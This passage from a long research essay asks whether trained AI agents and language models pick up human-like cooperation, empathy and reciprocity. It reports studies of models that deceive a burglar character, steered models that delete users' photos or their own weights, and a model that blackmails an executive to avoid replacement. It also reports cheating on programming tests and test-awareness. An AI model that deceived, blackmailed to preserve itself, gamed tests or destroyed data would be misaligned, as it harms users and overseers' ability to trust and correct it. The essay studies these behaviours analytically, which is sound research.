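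Evolution and gradient descent may also differ in how they affect spillover. A commenter on Millidge's essay observes that flinching at someone else's pain may barely affect how many offspring an animal has, so evolution could fail to remove it. But if the feeling makes an agent give up a reward, as the rats gave up food, gradient descent on that reward tends to remove the feeling.

### Building the overlap in

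Engineers can add the missing motive themselves. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) trained a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept working. A collision could harm either the robot or the cat, depending on their positions. The program estimated how good a situation was for the cat by swapping the two and applying the robot's own value function. It then combined this estimate with the robot's own prospects, using a weight for selfishness that the researchers chose.

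The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often. This helped them survive, because the cat was the only danger in the room and it left when injured. The less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. At the maximum selfishness setting, the cat's situation has no weight in the robot's choices, however well the program estimates that situation. The selfishness weight is therefore a version of Sotala's small addition, and the researchers supplied it.

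Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to increase the overlap inside language models. In their main test, the model and a burglar, Bob, both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in, and the researchers count sending him to the room with a cheap object as deception. For training, they wrote pairs of prompts in which a would-be thief needs a room recommended. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the thief was "you" or Bob. Gradient descent then reduced the squared difference between the model's internal activity at one layer on the two prompts. The table gives the share of deceptive answers. The treasure hunt and escape room were new scenarios, in which all three models gave deceptive answers at least 98% of the time before this training.

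| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect, so the training clearly changed something that a simple instruction didn't. But the training pushes a model to process Bob's case like its own, and so to give Bob the answer it would give itself. A thief choosing a room for himself would pick the one with the expensive object, which in this scenario happens to be the honest answer for Bob too. If Bob had wanted the cheap object, the model could have sent him to the wrong room out of the same habit. At least 95% of the time, the models could still say where Bob believed an object was, so they hadn't simply confused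 themselves with him. But the experiment doesn't show that they cared whether he got what he wanted.

Overlap was also only loosely related to behavior. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the average difference between self and other shrank in only one of the two main types of layer, the attention layers, where it went from 11 to about 7.7. *Artificial Empathy* criticizes the method as driven mainly by intuition and notes that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other.

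The same team also trained small agents that had never seen text. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and earned extra reward for luring a red agent to the fake one. Further training reduced the difference between the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was nearby and when it wasn't. The blue agent then behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent that ignored everyone else would also have perfect overlap by this measure, so the blue agent may have become honest because it took less notice of the red one.

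### Whose pain do language models represent?

These experiments created overlap on purpose, but recent work has looked at how language models distinguish themselves from others without such training. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found that 13 of 25 models with publicly available parameters represent their own messages differently from the rest of a conversation. Failing to make this distinction can cause practical problems. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) links the memories of two copies of a model and tests whether one copy mistakes its partner's assignment for its own. Such a mistake would be an extreme case of overlap without any concern for the partner.

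Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, come closest to testing whether a model has something like a wince. They compared the internal activity of 25 models on sentences about pain with their activity on control sentences, including some about fear and anger. The difference gave them a "pain direction", a pattern of activity that is stronger for pain than for the controls. They then measured how strong this pattern was in 420 short conversations, in standard deviations from each model's average.

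Conversations in which the user mistreated the model, such as by insulting or rejecting it, scored +0.43 on average. Neutral conversations scored −0.35, and those in which the user was suffering scored −0.60. The lowest score, −1.43, came from conversations in which the user had a migraine or a broken arm. If the models reused their own pain to represent the user's, the user's pain should have raised the score. The directions for fear and negative emotion did respond to the user's pain, scoring +0.38 and +0.29. So the models registered that something was wrong, but not through the pattern that responded to their own mistreatment.

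However, that pattern may represent harm to whoever speaks next rather than to the model in particular, because the researchers measured it just before the model replied. When they swapped the roles and measured it just before the user's reply, harm to the user scored +0.46 and harm to the assistant scored −0.52. Giving the model another character, such as a talking teapot, made little difference. Tagliabue and colleagues don't regard these tests as conclusive. If the pattern does follow the next speaker, the models use the same mechanism for both parties but still distinguish which one is the target, much as the small value function shared its eating weight.

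Activating the pain direction made models more likely to choose harmful actions. The researchers first trained three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they had feelings, then added the direction to the models' internal activity. The models chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without the added direction. Even if a user's suffering did activate this direction, the model wouldn't necessarily help.

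*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found a smaller gap between representing a feeling and responding to it. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a simple classifier could identify the emotion in a user's message from the model's internal activity with 63.6% accuracy. The model's replies only partly matched that emotion, and the match weakened most for negative emotions. A good reply to a sad person needn't be sad, so a weaker match doesn't prove indifference. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also represents emotions internally. But a model trained on human text could have learned such representations from people's descriptions of their feelings.

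## What do agents trained from scratch learn in social dilemmas?

Agents trained without human text are the best evidence about whether gradient descent would rediscover humans' cooperative shortcuts, because they can't have copied them from that text. Most of these agents learn to defect unless something in their training makes cooperation worth learning. In the simplest case, a little arithmetic is enough to predict this for both gradient descent and natural selection.

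### Why both optimizers arrive at defection

Suppose a share p of the population cooperates and everyone plays single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting earns 1 + p more.

Suppose an agent learns by policy gradient and cooperates with probability x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter and the formula keeps x between 0 and 1. Its expected reward is 3px + (4p + 1)(1 − x), and the slope of this reward with respect to θ is −x(1 − x)(1 + p). This is always negative, so every step makes cooperation less likely. If all the agents start by cooperating half the time and use a learning rate of 1, their cooperation rate falls to 41%, 33% and 27% over the first three steps.

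Biologists describe selection in such a population with the replicator equation, in which each type's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the type's payoff minus the population's average. For cooperators, this rate is −p(1 − p)(1 + p), the same expression as before with p in place of x. If agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, a population that starts with 50% cooperators has 33%, 18% and 6% in the next three generations. The proof that mutate-and-select search can amount to gradient descent doesn't cover agents that affect one another's scores, but here both processes reduce cooperation.

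The result would be different if an agent played a copy of itself and training accounted for the copy changing too. The agent's expected reward would then be 1 + 3x − x², which rises until x reaches 1. But standard methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment, so even an agent that plays its own copy learns to defect.

### Who meets whom

Random meetings are a strong assumption. Suppose instead that an agent meets its own type with probability r, called the assortment, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator now earns 3r + 3p(1 − r) and a defector earns r + (4p + 1)(1 − r), so the cooperator's advantage is 3r − 1 − (1 − r)p.

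When cooperators are very rare, p is close to 0 and the advantage is about 3r − 1, so they can spread if r is above 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, the advantage is about 4r − 2, so cooperators take over completely only if r is above 1/2. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles at a mix where p = (3r − 1)/(1 − r).

| Assortment r | Advantage when cooperators are rare | Advantage when almost all cooperate | Where selection leads |
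|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | Nobody cooperates |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Nobody cooperates |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 | One-third cooperate |
| 0.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 | Everyone cooperates |

Switching from selection to policy gradient did not change the outcome under random meetings, but raising r from 0 to 0.6 reversed it. So who meets whom can matter more than the optimizer.

Natural selection favors a type based on everything that happens to its carriers, including having cooperative partners. Policy gradient, however, compares the reward an agent got after cooperating with the reward it got after defecting. If a matchmaker has already sorted the agents, an agent faces the same partner whichever move it makes, so defecting still gets it more reward. Sorting helps a gradient learner only if its own cooperation brings it better partners soon enough to count towards its reward.

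### Early learners

Experiments from before 2025 are old by the field's standards, and most used tiny networks or tables. The earliest, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much future reward each move will bring and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, concludes from this work that a learner facing tit for tat learns to cooperate, and in a game of fixed length defects only in the last round. But two learners facing each other often end in mutual defection. Similar learners have sometimes cooperated in other studies, though Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, treat constant defection as the usual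 result for small networks and report the same tendency in language models trained by reinforcement learning.

An agent that defects in the last round could be calculating as Ana does, or it could have learned a reflex tied to the round number by trial and error. A researcher could test this by announcing a shorter game. An agent that calculates would defect in the new last round, while one with a reflex would not, because the game would end before the round that triggers it.

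In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) moved from single choices to behavior that takes many steps. They trained pairs of agents in two games. In Gathering, each agent earned 1 point per apple and could fire a beam at its rival. Two hits removed the rival for a while but earned nothing directly. In Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were close by when one of them caught it.

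After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents fired at rivals often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures led agents to hunt together more. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more likely to defect in both games, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, valuing the future more favors cooperation. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time and the extra apples come later, so patient agents are more likely to learn to do it.

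Enlarging the networks made agents fight more in Gathering, where aiming at a rival is harder than picking apples, but hunt alone less in Wolfpack, where coordinating is harder than chasing the prey alone. Both games could produce prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so the payoffs alone wouldn't have predicted this difference. If gradient descent favors behavior that is easy to learn, that could help or hurt cooperation, depending on the task.

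Leibo and colleagues interpret their model as covering only cooperation that arises "by habit", and one of their procedures supports this. To measure payoffs, they paired peaceful agents, which had trained where apples were plentiful, with aggressive ones. The peaceful agents didn't try to hit their rivals back, although both sides typically earn something when they take turns removing each other. They stayed peaceful after it had stopped being a good policy, as they would if they had learned a shortcut. But an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring others, so this habit may not have been social at all.

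### Shaping what a partner learns

Two ordinary learners defect partly because each ignores that the other is learning. Suppose you play the repeated game with such a learner. If you cooperate whatever it does, it earns 5 points a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so its next learning step is towards defection. If you play tit for tat and the game is likely enough to last, it earns more by always cooperating than by always defecting, so its next step is towards cooperation. Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for how its actions change what the other agent will learn.

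*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is its partner's predicted next update. That update depends on θ₁, so the gradient includes a term for how changing θ₁ would change it.

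The researchers ran each version 50 times on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the two players each earn −1 a round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect.

| Both agents' training | Probability of playing tit for tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary, policy gradient | 20.0% | −1.98 |
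| LOLA, policy gradient | 66.4% | −1.17 |

In another game, each agent had its own color. It earned 1 point for picking up any coin, but lost 2 points whenever the other agent picked up a coin of its color. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of color. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, or about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its behavior.

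In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's policy was five numbers, which gave its chance of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Such an agent can't count rounds or plan, so it acts by reflex. Tit for tat is a conditional strategy, but here it is also a shortcut, because an agent that had learned it would open every game by cooperating, even a single round with a stranger.

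LOLA agents made this calculation during training, to increase their own reward. When one met an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 a round and its partner −1.54. The researchers wrote the look-ahead term themselves, and in the main experiments they gave each agent direct access to the other's parameters. The result shows that gradient steps can reach reciprocity when researchers design the training to produce it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) had left even less to training. They trained a cooperative policy and a defecting one, then programmed agents to switch between them like tit for tat.

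LOLA also treats its partner as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in turn. *LOQA* (2024) lists several successors that try to fix this and other weaknesses. Piche and colleagues say LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

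### Friend or foe?

Baker kept the learning rule the same and changed what the agents knew about each other. In each training game, the agents shared a randomly chosen amount of their rewards, so an agent might benefit a lot from its partner's gain or not at all. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of these amounts, and one agent's estimate could be much more accurate than another's. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner gains from its success benefits from watching how the partner behaves.

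For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so the agents played the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with purely selfish training defected against each other, while those with the randomized training mostly cooperated. Baker then paired the cooperative agents with one program that always cooperated and another that always defected. The agents defected more against the defector, so they had learned a conditional strategy. This reciprocity never emerged when agents in training shared rewards equally with their teammates and knew exactly who their teammates were.

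Baker also tested whether agents would learn to use reputation. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. Baker replaced one of them with a player that always cooperated or always defected, and kept the agent under test out of play until the last round. That agent usually treated the replacement as the replacement had treated others. Agents had more trouble judging two partners with different histories. In the best runs, they cooperated up to 60% more with an earlier ally than with a defector, but only if they had also trained against past versions of themselves.

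The agents didn't always cooperate with everyone. In a simulated world with enough food for two of three agents, two of them learned to keep the third away from the food, and a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in a game.

These results resemble Delton's simulations, in which agents that couldn't tell a single meeting from the start of a relationship evolved to be generous. Baker's agents kept cooperating even when they knew for certain that they shared no rewards. However, a selfish player would also have reason to reciprocate if the game was likely to continue, and the agents never saw how long a game would last. Telling them that a game had only one round would help show whether they cooperated out of habit or self-interest. The agents were also often rewarded for their partners' success during training, so their behavior is imperfect evidence that gradient descent would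 rediscover the shortcuts evolution found.

### Evolving what an agent wants

Human genes supply drives, and experience then shapes behavior around them. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of this arrangement in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Gradient learning trained each agent's behavior, but a small inner network adjusted the agent's reward. This network took in how much each player had recently earned and produced a number, roughly like a feeling, that was added to the agent's own reward. An evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the inner networks, favoring those whose agents had earned the most.

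Each game had five players from a population of 50 agents. In Cleanup, apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a distant water supply, and cleaning earned no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so picking too many destroyed the crop. The researchers either drew the players at random or grouped them by how cooperative they had recently been. In one version, all five players in a game used the same inner network, which evolution selected based on the group's total reward.

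| Partners | Inner reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One network per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Sorted | None | No better | No better |
| Sorted | One network per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One network per group | Very high | Very high |

Assortment alone did not help. This fits the catch for gradient learners, because the sorting took place between games. Within a game, an agent that went to clean still lost apples and faced the same four partners. Evolution could use the sorting because it selected agents on their results over many games, and an inner reward could then reinforce cooperation as it happened. Wang and colleagues describe this as distilling the long timescale of evolution into the short one of learning.

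In Cleanup, the best inner networks gave the agent extra reward when other players were rewarded. Of these experiments, this comes closest to Carla's terminal concern, since the extra reward doesn't depend on getting anything back. This could be checked by continuing training with partners who never clean. An agent that had only learned to reciprocate should stop cleaning, while an agent with this inner reward should keep cleaning if the reward is large enough.

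But evolution found the concern, and gradient descent only learned how to act on it. Every agent was also given a perfect reading of what the others earned, and when the agents shared an inner network, selection was for the good of the group. When each agent had its own inner network and met random partners, even evolution left them selfish, or nearly so.

### Relatives

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built concern for the partner directly into the reward. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and rewarded it with its own payoff plus h times its partner's, where h was the proportion of genes the two agents shared. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such an agent would cooperate with a cooperator if h was at least 2/3, the same threshold as for Carla.

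The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes. They played prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating cost an agent c and gave its partner b. Agents could recognize individual opponents but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate when h, the fraction of genes they shared with their partner, was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. For example, if b is twice c, an agent should cooperate with the 22 agents, itself included, that share at least four of its six genes. Without the shared reward, all the agents defected.

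These agents had a separate table entry for each opponent, did not remember past games and gave no weight to future ones. So they learned to be kind to particular individuals out of habit, without being able to work out why. This could be tested by changing an opponent's genes and stopping the learning. The old habit should remain, since the agent responds only to the opponent's identity.

In the second experiment, agents couldn't recognize opponents, so they had to treat them all alike. The researchers placed 64 agents in eight communities of relatives and varied the number of links between communities. Fewer outside links led to more cooperation, again because of assortment. But the researchers had supplied the reward that made agents care about relatives. The experiments show that simple learners respond to such a reward as the theory predicts, but they don't show where the reward would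 come from.

### Cooperation without a helping hand

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for rediscovery. It trained sequence models, networks that choose each move from the full history of the game so far. Each agent tried to maximize only its own reward, and the training used no special learning rule. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, the same form as the LOLA agents' policies. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

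The agents learned to cooperate with each other. They defected if the researchers told them at the start who their partner was, or if they trained only against another learner, without simple programs as partners. Cooperation needed both varied partners and uncertainty about which one they faced, much as in Baker's experiments, though the runs without simple programs also lacked some early training on varied games.

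Weis and colleagues split the training into steps to see why this worked. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to identify each one within a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

An extortioner cooperates just often enough to make cooperating with it worthwhile. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it might cooperate 11 times in 13 after mutual cooperation, half the time after its partner has exploited it, 7 times in 26 after exploiting its partner, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round, while the extortioner earns about 3.7. A partner that always defects soon gets only 1 point a round, so an agent that adapts will cooperate even though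 the extortioner earns more.

Finally, the researchers paired two extortioners and let them keep learning. Each pressured the other into becoming more cooperative, first within a game and then, through training, from one game to the next. Nobody had programmed this behavior, which is called opponent shaping. If both had followed the fixed rule above, they would have ended in mutual defection.

These agents had learned a conditional strategy that developed out of extortion, which doesn't suggest that they cared about their partner. An agent that finds the best reply to each simple program will defect in every round against a program that always cooperates. Ben would probably not do this, and Carla wouldn't if she cared enough.

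It is harder to say whether the agents were calculating, because the researchers used two training methods. With one, the agent simulated how the game might continue after each possible move and favored moves that led to more reward. It then trained on the moves it had chosen, so it gradually learned to favor them before looking ahead. With the other method, a standard policy gradient algorithm, the agent did not run these simulations. Both kinds of agent cooperated, so we can't tell from their moves alone which kind was playing. Switching off the first agent's look-ahead would show how much of its cooperation had become habit.

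It would also be useful to test what happens when agents are told which round is last. The researchers chose 100 rounds because their small networks would treat a game of that length as almost endless. Nash suspected that people couldn't reason backwards from the end of such a long game either. A more capable agent might be able to, and the same training could then lead it to defect.

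## Do language models inherit the shortcuts from human text?

A language model could acquire a cooperative habit by learning to predict text written by people who had it, whereas agents trained without human text have to discover cooperation in games that reward it.

### Learning a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe how language models might inherit these shortcuts. They gave a Claude model that had only been pretrained the start of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David has to choose between helping a friend and getting the job, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To write this continuation, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting many such passages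 should teach a model how people act when they feel loyal, guilty or tempted, even though nothing in pretraining rewards it for cooperating with anyone.

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training refines one of the characters, or personas, that a model can produce, and that the traits of this persona, the Assistant, then largely determine how the AI system behaves. Traits are linked, so training one can bring in others. For example, models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests have also expressed a wish to harm humans, as a malicious programmer might. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then only a sign of following instructions. Similarly, training on honest and helpful replies might bring in other habits of honest and helpful people, such as returning favors, without anyone rewarding those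 habits.

On one version of this idea, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a pretrained model treats Ana and Ben as equally likely templates for the Assistant, and an example shows the Assistant reporting a double refund that nobody else would have noticed. If Ben would do this 90% of the time and Ana 10%, the odds become 9 to 1 for Ben, and a second such example makes them 81 to 1. But if the shopkeeper is about to check the accounts in every example, Ana reports the refunds too and the odds stay even. Marks and colleagues think treating training purely as evidence is somewhat too strong. Still, the example shows how raters who reward only the good behavior they can check might end up with an Assistant that behaves like Ana.

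### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a model becomes like people by learning to predict them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. She becomes good at acting drunk but stays sober. If she did get drunk, she might confuse one drunk with another, so training that rewarded accurate predictions would sober her up. The book compares a language model to someone shut in a box who has to predict a conversation between two aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model trained only on humanity's kind words would still be performing kindness, even if its writing moved readers to tears.

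Drunkenness is a convenient example because it makes people worse at careful work, which a sense of fairness doesn't. But a model that was always fair would be bad at predicting the people who cheat in its training text. Pretraining should therefore produce a model that can switch fairness on for some characters and off for others. Marks and colleagues could accept all of this, since they attribute the traits to the character and not to the predictor. The disagreement is about what controls the AI system's actions.

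They describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, it might contain a simple router that picks personas to serve some purpose, such as keeping the user engaged. The Assistant might also be a role that another humanlike persona is playing.

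Suppose the Assistant is Ben. If the model only runs Ben, the system returns the wallet without weighing the gains, even when cheating is safe. This is a cooperative shortcut by definition, whether or not the system feels anything. If a shoggoth is playing Ben, the cooperation is calculated and lasts only while playing Ben is useful. The two systems could behave identically in every situation that resembles their training.

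Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actress, and say that anyone who expects her to come to resemble her role needs an additional argument. Marks and colleagues offer one. They argue that once a model can simulate people, reusing that ability is a simpler way to produce a helpful assistant than developing a new agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. The argument is weaker for models with very extensive post-training, which has more opportunity to create something new.

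One of their experiments suggests that post-training changes more than the character. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide between a dice puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water, and the text stops just before the result. The model has to continue the user's sentence instead of replying. It wrote "heads", which led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. A neutral simulator would have no reason to favor heads, but we would also expect this preference from the Assistant, not from an alien. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

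### Turning an emotion up or down

If a model has inherited something like guilt or sympathy, changing its internal representation of that emotion should change its behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this for several emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and averaged its internal activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to each one, such as desperation. They could then add this pattern to the model's activity or subtract it.

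In one test, the model played a company's email assistant and learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without intervention, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers added desperation and to 66% when they subtracted calm. It fell to 0% when they subtracted desperation or added calm. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with desperation strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly increased. In one transcript with added desperation, it cheated without visible emotion in its text.

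Reducing the model's nervousness also made it blackmail more often and express few moral reservations, so nervousness seems to act partly as a conscience. Adding love made the model more likely to flatter people. For example, when a user feared that their paintings predicted disasters, the model called this a gift.

These representations clearly affect behavior in humanlike ways, but Yudkowsky and Soares's actress would also need some idea of desperation to play a desperate person. The model used one set of patterns for whoever was speaking, including the Assistant, and another for the other party. The patterns mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas human guilt can influence people long after the act that caused it. However, a model can look back at earlier text to recover what a character felt. The 171 emotions included guilt, but the main case studies covered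 blackmail, cheating on programming tests and flattery, so they don't show whether guilt would stop a model from defecting.

### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how language models behave in social dilemmas. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The models played four games:

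- A prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0.
- A public goods game with three players, in which each does best by letting the others contribute.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- The traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

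In single games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In another, the models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record.

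The other two mechanisms let the models design their own solution and vote on it. A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so a player who refuses to delegate when the other delegates gets at most 1 point instead of 2. A contract changes the payoffs. If a defector has to give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

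The table gives the average score across the four games, scaled so that everyone gets 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps of selection among the models, in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Partner's record | 0.32 | – |
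| Partner's record and earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without repetition, mediators or contracts, selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. With any of these mechanisms, cooperation became almost universal because the models that handled the mechanism badly became rarer. However, selection only changed how common each model was, and the models themselves learned nothing.

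The cooperation that survived looks mostly like Ana's. In their written reasoning, the models usually appealed to their own gains or to equilibrium strategies, and in the single games they almost never mentioned trust or the good of the group. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which makes little sense as gratitude or as calculation.

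But the researchers had told every model to maximize its own points, in effect asking it to behave like Ana. A kind person may still play Monopoly to win. The results therefore show that models can set aside any cooperative habits they have when instructed to, not that they have none. Still, a habit as stubborn as Ben's should sometimes have shown through. GPT-4o's cooperation may not be an example of this, because in some cases the model identified one move as always better and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

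### Why earlier models looked nicer

Earlier studies often found much more cooperation. *Nicer than humans*, by Fontana and colleagues, found that older models were unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Part of the difference comes from the models themselves, as GPT-4o shows. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that newer models defect even without reasoning because developers now train them all on text produced by reasoning models.

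The prompt also matters. In the dictator game, one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. The basic prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model only that it is a decision maker with $100 to divide between itself and another player. It doesn't tell the model to keep as much as possible, so an equal split is a natural answer. Other versions call the model "generous" or "selfish". *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) questions whether earlier findings from this game hold up when the wording changes, and proposes testing several neutral versions of the instructions to get a more reliable baseline.

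Some games also make cooperation easier than others. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if all the others cooperate too. The cooperation rate rose from 0% to 96.7% once each model could send a one-word message. This shows how well the models can coordinate, but not that they would resist a temptation to cheat.

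The same researchers tried messages in a public goods game with punishment, where that temptation exists. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among four players, so each token returned 0.4 to the giver. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell by almost a third because other agents exploited and punished those that announced they would cooperate. When the multiplier was 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%, but each token then returned a full token to the giver, so agents lost nothing by contributing.

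### Would a model make human mistakes?

A model can learn from books that fairness is good and repeat this when asked. Better evidence of an inherited shortcut would be the model making the same mistakes that people make out of habit, such as giving money to an anonymous stranger they will never meet again, behaving better when watched by someone who can't affect them, or favoring their own group when the grouping is meaningless.

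Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 models with published results from human experiments. In a public goods game, people typically contribute about half their money at first and less in later rounds. Eight out of 11 models made first contributions close to the human figure, but no model matched people's contributions at the end. No model fell within the human range of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either. The models seem to have learned how people start, but not the habits that lead people to give less later. One model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the prompt listed the same two moves in the opposite order, which is hard to explain as either a human habit or a calculation.

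Bin Tareaf also changed the familiar ultimatum game to separate memory from calculation. In the ordinary game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People reject about 16% of offers overall, usually because the offers seem unfair. In the new version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting, so an offer of 37 was worth less than a refusal. Many people would probably accept that offer in the ordinary game. Only the one model with special training in reasoning set its threshold for accepting offers where the new payoffs required. Two moved part of the way, two moved in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Another had none in the ordinary game but adopted the usual human threshold when the payoffs changed, as we might expect if it had memorized the human result and applied it in the wrong place.

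There is less evidence about being watched. *SODE* (2026) tells models either that a public record will show their choice to future partners or that the choice is anonymous. Ana would cooperate more in public too, so the useful measure is how much models still cooperate when the choice is anonymous. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models used a more varied vocabulary when the prompt said that university researchers were observing them, but this is a change in style, not generosity. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail test because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. Ana would behave well in a test too, so this isn't evidence of a human habit.

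*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which people randomly assigned to meaningless groups often give more to members of their own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models for the same favoritism. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with names such as Blue and Gold, and each copy divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

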